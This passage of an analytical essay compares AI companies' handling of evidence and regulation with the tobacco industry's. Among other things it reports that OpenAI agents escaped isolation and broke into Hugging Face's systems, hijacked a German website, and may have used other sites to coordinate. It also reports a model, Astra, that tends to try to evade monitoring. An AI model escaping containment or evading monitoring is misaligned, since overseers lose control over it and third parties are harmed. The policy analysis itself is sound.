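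The resemblance is striking but proves little, because whether such a statement is honest depends on the evidence available at the time. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report had settled the main question, whereas doubts like Singer's were still reasonable in 1990. Casper and colleagues also group Newsom with those who opposed SB 1047 because the risks it addressed had not been observed, although he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

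They make a more specific criticism of the article by Bommasani and colleagues, which did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

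Readers needed that information to judge the article. But Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for most of the authors, and an undisclosed tie does not make an argument wrong. The article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, which a company hoping to keep regulators ignorant would not want. Casper and colleagues accept this, but complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also thank Bommasani for discussions, which suggests an ordinary academic disagreement. The two groups differ mainly over whether governments should make companies produce evidence now.

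### Evidence since the veto

Later evidence has strengthened both sides. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. People who ask about marginal risk want this kind of test, and the result favours those who doubted the danger.

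But a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose one novice in ten would succeed without AI, and AI doubled that to one in five. The trial, with its participants split evenly into two groups, would detect the difference only about four times in ten. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and its results may not apply to trained biologists.

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated while OpenAI tested their hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in showed that a developer could lose control of its own agents, although the University of Bath's press release had described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It did far less damage than SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and it is little evidence about the risk from biological weapons. Nobody can know whether the bill's audits and safety plans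 would have prevented the break-in.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

In June 2025, the experts whom Newsom had asked for an analysis, led by Li and two others, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They used the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as case studies of what happens when companies keep what they know to themselves, and recommended more disclosure, outside checks and incident reports. They also advised policymakers to consider forecasts and modelling as well as harms already observed. Li therefore backed rules that could expose her own company to more scrutiny.

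Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws include most of SB 1047's provisions for gathering evidence but not its duty of care.

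| Would a developer have to... | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe? | Yes | No | No |
| Publish its safety plan or framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state? | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut its models down? | Yes | No | No |

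SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them takes in more than the maximum first fine in an average day.

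New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A company might therefore not have to report a near miss under that provision, although near misses could provide evidence before anyone is hurt.

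The state will also exempt incident reports from its public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keep details from attackers, but outside scientists will have to rely on what officials choose to release. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could at least share the reports with each other through a platform financial regulators already use.

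New York has only begun to hire staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Kathy Hochul said then that the state could also require an AI "kill switch", an idea that opponents of SB 1047 had attacked two years earlier. In November the attorney general created a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

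### Pre-emption and campaign money

Congress could still override these state laws through pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state's law, and SB 53 remained in force, although *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a ban on state regulation.

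Supporters of pre-emption fairly argue that companies would find one national rule easier to follow than fifty different ones. A federal law with its own safety rules would resolve the complaint in OpenAI's 2024 letter. The House's ban would have blocked the state rules without replacing them. Birhane and colleagues note that the tobacco industry also used pre-emption. Pre-emption suits a company that has warned of a danger and so cannot credibly deny it.

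The industry has also spent money on elections. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed political spending of tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. But the news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

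### Counting industry influence in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to map how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, political donations and playing down risks, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

That number does not measure how much capture occurs, and they write that they did not try to measure it. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had chosen for being about regulation and industry influence. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI law. The hand-picked articles averaged 3.2 instances each and the Reuters articles 2.3. The categories also include legal and routine conduct, such as lobbying.

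The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance on which they could not agree. This makes the final list more careful, but another team might still produce a different one.

News stories also leave out much of what companies tell officials directly, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) instead examines the evidence in public comments to regulators. Still, the articles give some idea of how people publicly justify resisting AI rules. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Both arguments are about the downsides of regulation, and someone can make them without disputing that AI is dangerous.

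## What AI companies fund, cite and withhold

A company can oppose AI rules because of their cost without disputing any science. But AI companies also pay for much of the research on AI, send evidence to regulators, and hold results about their own models that outsiders cannot see. The tobacco companies funded research to keep the question of harm open, and DuPont did the same by withholding its results.

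### Money for university researchers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Using data from 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

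| Professors | Had received direct funding | Had any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who published too little about their funding. The count of direct funding excludes 118 of them, so the share for all professors could be from 29 to 73 per cent. The wider count includes internships and doctoral fellowships that may have ended long before. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general (48 of 83, also 58 per cent). The companies may have been funding AI research of every kind, with no special interest in people who might criticise them.

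Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money can distort research even if the companies don't set out to influence academics, because professors who need grants will adapt their questions to what sponsors like. They do not claim that the companies intend this, because they had no archive of internal documents like the one that exposed the tobacco industry. Google made a similar argument about funding when it questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, because Oracle had funded the group and stood to gain from hurting Google.

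Newer studies mostly count papers and money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more often than others and are more insular in what they cite. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. It also reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

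Companies have also begun to pay for research on how society will cope with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, only part of which is for technical work on resilience to AI, and $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. By comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems. Academics in this field could easily come to depend on the companies they study.

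### Whether the money changes the results

These figures don't show that sponsored research is biased. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language-processing research, counts any academic who also works for a company as having a conflict of interest, whether or not the academic acts on it. Academics can have good reasons to work with companies, which own data and equipment that universities lack.

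Readers can allow for a company tie if they know about it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, discloses that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. It also discloses that some of the companies in its sample help fund the MIT research groups behind it, and states that those companies had no influence on the study. Readers cannot verify that statement, but they know to look for signs of influence. The policy article in which Casper and colleagues found five authors with undisclosed company ties gave readers no such warning.

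The closest thing to a measured difference is in the topics that companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and paid less and less attention to problems that appear once people are using it, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features, misinformation, and AI in healthcare and finance.

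This pattern could suit the companies, because lawsuits arise from harm to customers. The tobacco industry's research committee similarly funded research on the basic biology of cancer and mostly avoided studying cigarettes. But a company that tests its own model for dangerous behaviour is studying its product directly, which the committee seldom did. Companies also have a practical reason to specialise in such tests, since outsiders usually cannot access a model before its release. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers data on how people use the models after release.

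Company research also compares well with academic research on one measure of quality, how well papers document their methods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) checked this for papers at five AI conferences. Academic papers did better from 2014 to 2017, but papers with at least one industry author have done better since 2018. This may be partly because companies now publish a smaller share of the papers, and those that remain may come from staff who work much as academics do. Good documentation makes a false result easier to catch, but only if the company publishes the study.

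No one appears to have measured a funding effect in AI risk research. Researchers could do so by copying Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking reviews. They would collect papers on a single question, such as whether AI models help novices to make weapons, and have assessors record each paper's conclusion without knowing who wrote it. They would then compare the conclusions of papers with and without company funding. If 20 per cent of independent papers and 40 per cent of sponsored ones found little danger, about 80 papers of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

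The hard part would be deciding which conclusions suit the sponsor. A tobacco company always preferred findings that smoke was harmless. A finding that an AI company's model is dangerously capable may embarrass the company or impress investors.

### Evidence in comments to regulators

American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study that University of Washington researchers published in November 2026, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations, and compared how many each type of commenter made in comments of equal length.

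| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses | 95 per cent confidence interval | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | | 4.0 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 times | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

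Businesses also cited mostly websites, about six for every research article. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than businesses did, but about as many research articles. The researchers suggest that businesses may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

Casper and colleagues complained that calls for more evidence can serve to delay AI rules. The low number of citations fits that complaint, since a firm that cared mainly about evidence would presumably provide it. The researchers write that the low number "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and describe those calls as a potential delay tactic.

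A count of citations can't establish that. "Business" here means any firm, so a bank worried about paperwork counts the same as an AI developer. The researchers also did not check whether the firms that called for evidence were the ones that cited little. Someone who argues that evidence is missing has less to cite than someone who argues that a harm is real, even if both are honest.

In the AI comments, businesses did not submit more technical information or cite more formal literature than other groups. This also counts against the accusation that firms flood regulators with science. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how well-funded participants can gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else. Tobacco and oil companies paid for whole research programmes and could have used them this way.

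The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference between the groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

The study would miss some ways a company could overwhelm an agency with evidence. The researchers counted citations in the comments themselves but not supporting papers attached to them. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large number of papers this way. Lobbyists' meetings and testimony to Congress are a bigger gap, because companies can present evidence there without citing it in a public comment.

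### Google's review of sensitive topics

Citation counts also exclude results that companies never release. The first big public dispute over withholding AI research came in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper argued that AI that mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at Google, said it dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them.

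Later that month Reuters reported that Google had tightened its control over research earlier in the year. According to the story, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects, including content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

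Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed all references to Google products, including YouTube.

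The changes to another paper are easier to defend. It showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. After Google's review, the researchers removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law. The passage was not a scientific result, and any lawyer who read the paper could work out the legal implications. Google still published the main finding, which was damaging, whereas the changes to the recommendation paper removed the warning itself.

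Google's scientists published more than 200 papers on responsible AI that year, so the company did not block all work on the subject. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, thought the rules could still amount to censorship if Google blocked papers for reasons that good peer reviewers would not accept.

### OpenAI's economic research

In 2025 *Wired* reported a similar complaint about OpenAI. Its sources said the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic downsides, such as lost jobs, and preferred favourable ones. At least two members of the economic research team had left over the issue. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

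OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's work covered "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that because the company puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore took this to mean that staff should build solutions and not just publish problems. Economists cannot build a solution to the job losses they forecast, and governments might want those forecasts, though the advice may be sensible for engineers.

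The chief economist's reporting line gives the critics some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who had made his name in political damage control. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If OpenAI held back equally sound estimates of job losses at the same time, that would be selective publication.

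However, these reports do not identify any study that OpenAI held back. Most of the sources were anonymous, and a researcher who resigns over a disagreement sees only one side of it. Miles Brundage, who left as head of policy research in October 2024, also complained that it was hard to publish on everything he thought important, but he attributed this to OpenAI's prominence and the number of people who reviewed what it put out. Inconvenient findings can go unpublished this way at a cautious company even if nobody decides to hide them.

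### The dismissals of October 2026

Cunningham later joined METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in.

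OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. When the three published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

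The researchers' accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking to the press concerns about whether people could still monitor Astra, OpenAI's latest model.

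Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and the accusation about an executive's email would be serious if Wang had no good explanation. The dismissals also came too late to keep METR's report from the public, but the three wrote in their letter that colleagues were now "afraid to speak" and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the firings, staff who don't know it may tell the next auditor less.

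### Damaging findings that companies publish

AI companies also disclose unflattering facts about their own products, as Google did when it published the finding about personal data. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring, according to a letter to the company that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published in September. Blumenthal used the admission against OpenAI, asking why it had released such a model only weeks after its agents had hacked other firms.

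This admission was awkward for a company that needs people to trust its models. It may also be better evidence of openness than OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself, whereas outsiders would have had more trouble finding out how well OpenAI could monitor its own model. But according to Forlini, the news site *The Information* published an article on these concerns on 1 September, and the admission counts for less if OpenAI made it after that.

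Such disclosures show that a laboratory does not hide everything unfavourable. Someone who wanted to keep the dangers of AI in doubt would have little reason to admit that a new model might try to evade monitoring. The disclosures also let other laboratories check their own models for the same fault, and let regulators ask about it.

A company can publish some bad results and still withhold worse ones. Suppose one laboratory has ten damaging findings and another has a hundred, and each publishes eight. Outsiders might think them equally candid, although the first has released 80 per cent of its damaging findings and the second only 8 per cent. A company might also report strange behaviour in experiments, which makes interesting research, more openly than harm to customers, which could reduce sales or lead to a lawsuit. Nobody has shown that AI companies do this, but Meta took part in a large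 published experiment on the effects of leaving Facebook, and the public still learned of its unpublished pilot only through a lawsuit.

OpenAI's choices about what to disclose have already raised suspicion. In his September letter, Blumenthal also asked the company about the hijacking of a German website, when it had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed these incidents. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about the hijacking by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI knew of an incident before the Hugging Face break-in and did not disclose it, though it may have been frank about Astra.

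A company applying for approval of a new medicine must give the FDA full reports of its safety investigations, so it cannot choose which ones to disclose. The new state laws on frontier AI require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but an AI company could comply without handing over every internal study.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

An outside evaluator with access to a company's files can compare what the company knows with what it tells the public. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build better models could improve them faster than it can check their safety. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

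Readers could not see most of the reasons for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

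The reason is plausible. If a document shows which methods have doubled the speed of research, a rival could copy them, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast would not want that. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead and make it harder for critics to argue that the company is moving too fast. These motives can coexist, and readers cannot tell from the redacted text which of them applied.

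METR's terms limited how much Anthropic could conceal. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. DuPont's neighbours had no such list and did not know there was anything to ask for. OpenAI has published some information about the confidentiality and publication rules for its outside testers.

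The evaluators also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described the speed-up in the public version as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

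The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out doubt that Anthropic had recorded privately. Although this reverses the usual pattern of manufactured doubt, it can still reassure readers, who would think the company was clear of a line it might already have crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

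The gap was small, and Anthropic had allowed METR to find it and write about it. Other scientists still have to take METR's main judgement largely on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody else can check which fits best.

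## AI companies that warn of catastrophe

Anthropic may have played down how much AI was speeding up its research, but it does not deny that AI could be dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco executives never gave a comparable warning about cigarettes. Some critics think the AI companies' warnings divert attention from the harm AI already does, and others think companies use them to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. The warnings may also be sincere, even if the companies often act against them.

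### The claim that extinction talk is a diversion

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives have abandoned the tobacco industry's approach of asking for more evidence of harm. Instead, they talk about future threats, which makes current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and they present themselves as the only people who can control what they have built.

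Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed kept to it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules American companies had written. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

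This sequence does not show that the warnings weakened the law. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 included rules on discrimination as well as on the most powerful models, and businesses' earlier complaints about its cost were unrelated to extinction. Executives might also have ignored the moratorium because their rivals were ignoring it. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have seen how well the story worked and kept telling it than to have followed a secret plan.

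*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the diversion argument into steps and finds most of them doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, but they could do this without mentioning extinction.

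Politicians can also use current harms to draw attention away from future ones. Zoe Lofgren, for example, objected that SB 1047 neglected discrimination and deepfakes.

Critics also suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone would seem capable of ordinary office work. A reputation for caution can help sales, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers. But a bank that wants a reliable chatbot is buying it for its reliability, not its potential to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that the main cause of public hostility was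 a lack of trust in the companies.

### A test of the diversion claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its current harms. Their three online experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

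One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

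| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

\* Statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

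The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but only one rating of immediate harms fell. That fall had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment, which asked each participant about every harm. In all the June groups, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

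The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two. The experiments also measured the effect of only five headlines, and years of coverage might have a larger effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction talk shifts research funding and regulators' attention.

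### The charge of winning rules through fear

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

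People who distrust big business make much the same charge. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks letting the companies decide how governments treat them is a more immediate danger than the catastrophe they warn about.

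SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year. This is evidence against Sacks's view, which implies that Anthropic should favour rules that small firms would struggle to afford. Amodei says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company proposed an early version of the exemption to protect start-ups. He told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

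The exemption does not cover rivals just above the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for such a developer but less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The law could therefore help Anthropic a little against mid-sized competitors, though a cost of 1 per cent of revenue would rarely drive one out of business.

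Sacks repeated the charge that August, warning that a federal agency for AI would make models wait for approval. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that restaurant chains probably find compliance easier than family businesses do, but argued that the public is still better off with food safety rules. The risk of capture depends on what a rule requires and whom it covers. An approval system with long waits would favour established companies far more than a duty to publish a safety plan would.

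The leading companies also disagree too much for a single strategy to explain their lobbying. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that no major laboratory other than Anthropic backed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI had already differed over SB 1047 the year before. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

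OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most sharply in Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI backed a bill, SB 3444, to protect developers from liability if AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of damage. The bill would have protected developers only if they published a safety plan and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

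Tobacco companies avoided paying sick smokers by disputing that cigarettes had caused their illnesses. Under SB 3444, victims could have proved that an AI model caused a disaster and still lost. A company with that protection has much less need to manufacture doubt about the danger. But OpenAI also endorsed a stricter Illinois law that requires annual independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

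### Sincere warnings and commercial pressure

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that companies cannot have invented the warnings, because many company leaders gave them before they had companies. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The concern therefore extends well beyond the companies, although an executive could still exploit other people's sincere fear.

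In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, also asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the danger remains.

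After its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but it is not conclusive because OpenAI also had lawsuits and regulators to fear after the break-in.

Competition explains why a company might warn of danger and keep building, but not why it would oppose a law that also bound its competitors. SB 1047 would have covered every developer of very large models operating in California, so OpenAI could have complied without falling behind the others. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable, but a wish to avoid costs and lawsuits probably also contributed to its opposition.

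Anthropic has also resisted restrictions on its own products. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, after officials concluded that users could bypass a safeguard and use the model to find software flaws. The company argued that a narrow weakness did not justify cutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users, according to Virginia Business. It may have been right about that weakness, but it was now asking the government for stronger grounds to act, as companies in other industries do when a rule threatens their sales.

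### The August 2026 letter on cyberattacks

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned that cyberattacks using AI would become far more common within months. In their open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), they urged governments to fund and coordinate better defences. They also asked AI companies to give defenders funding, training and access to models, but did not ask governments to impose binding rules on those companies. Axios noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that the signatories set no deadlines and made no specific commitments.

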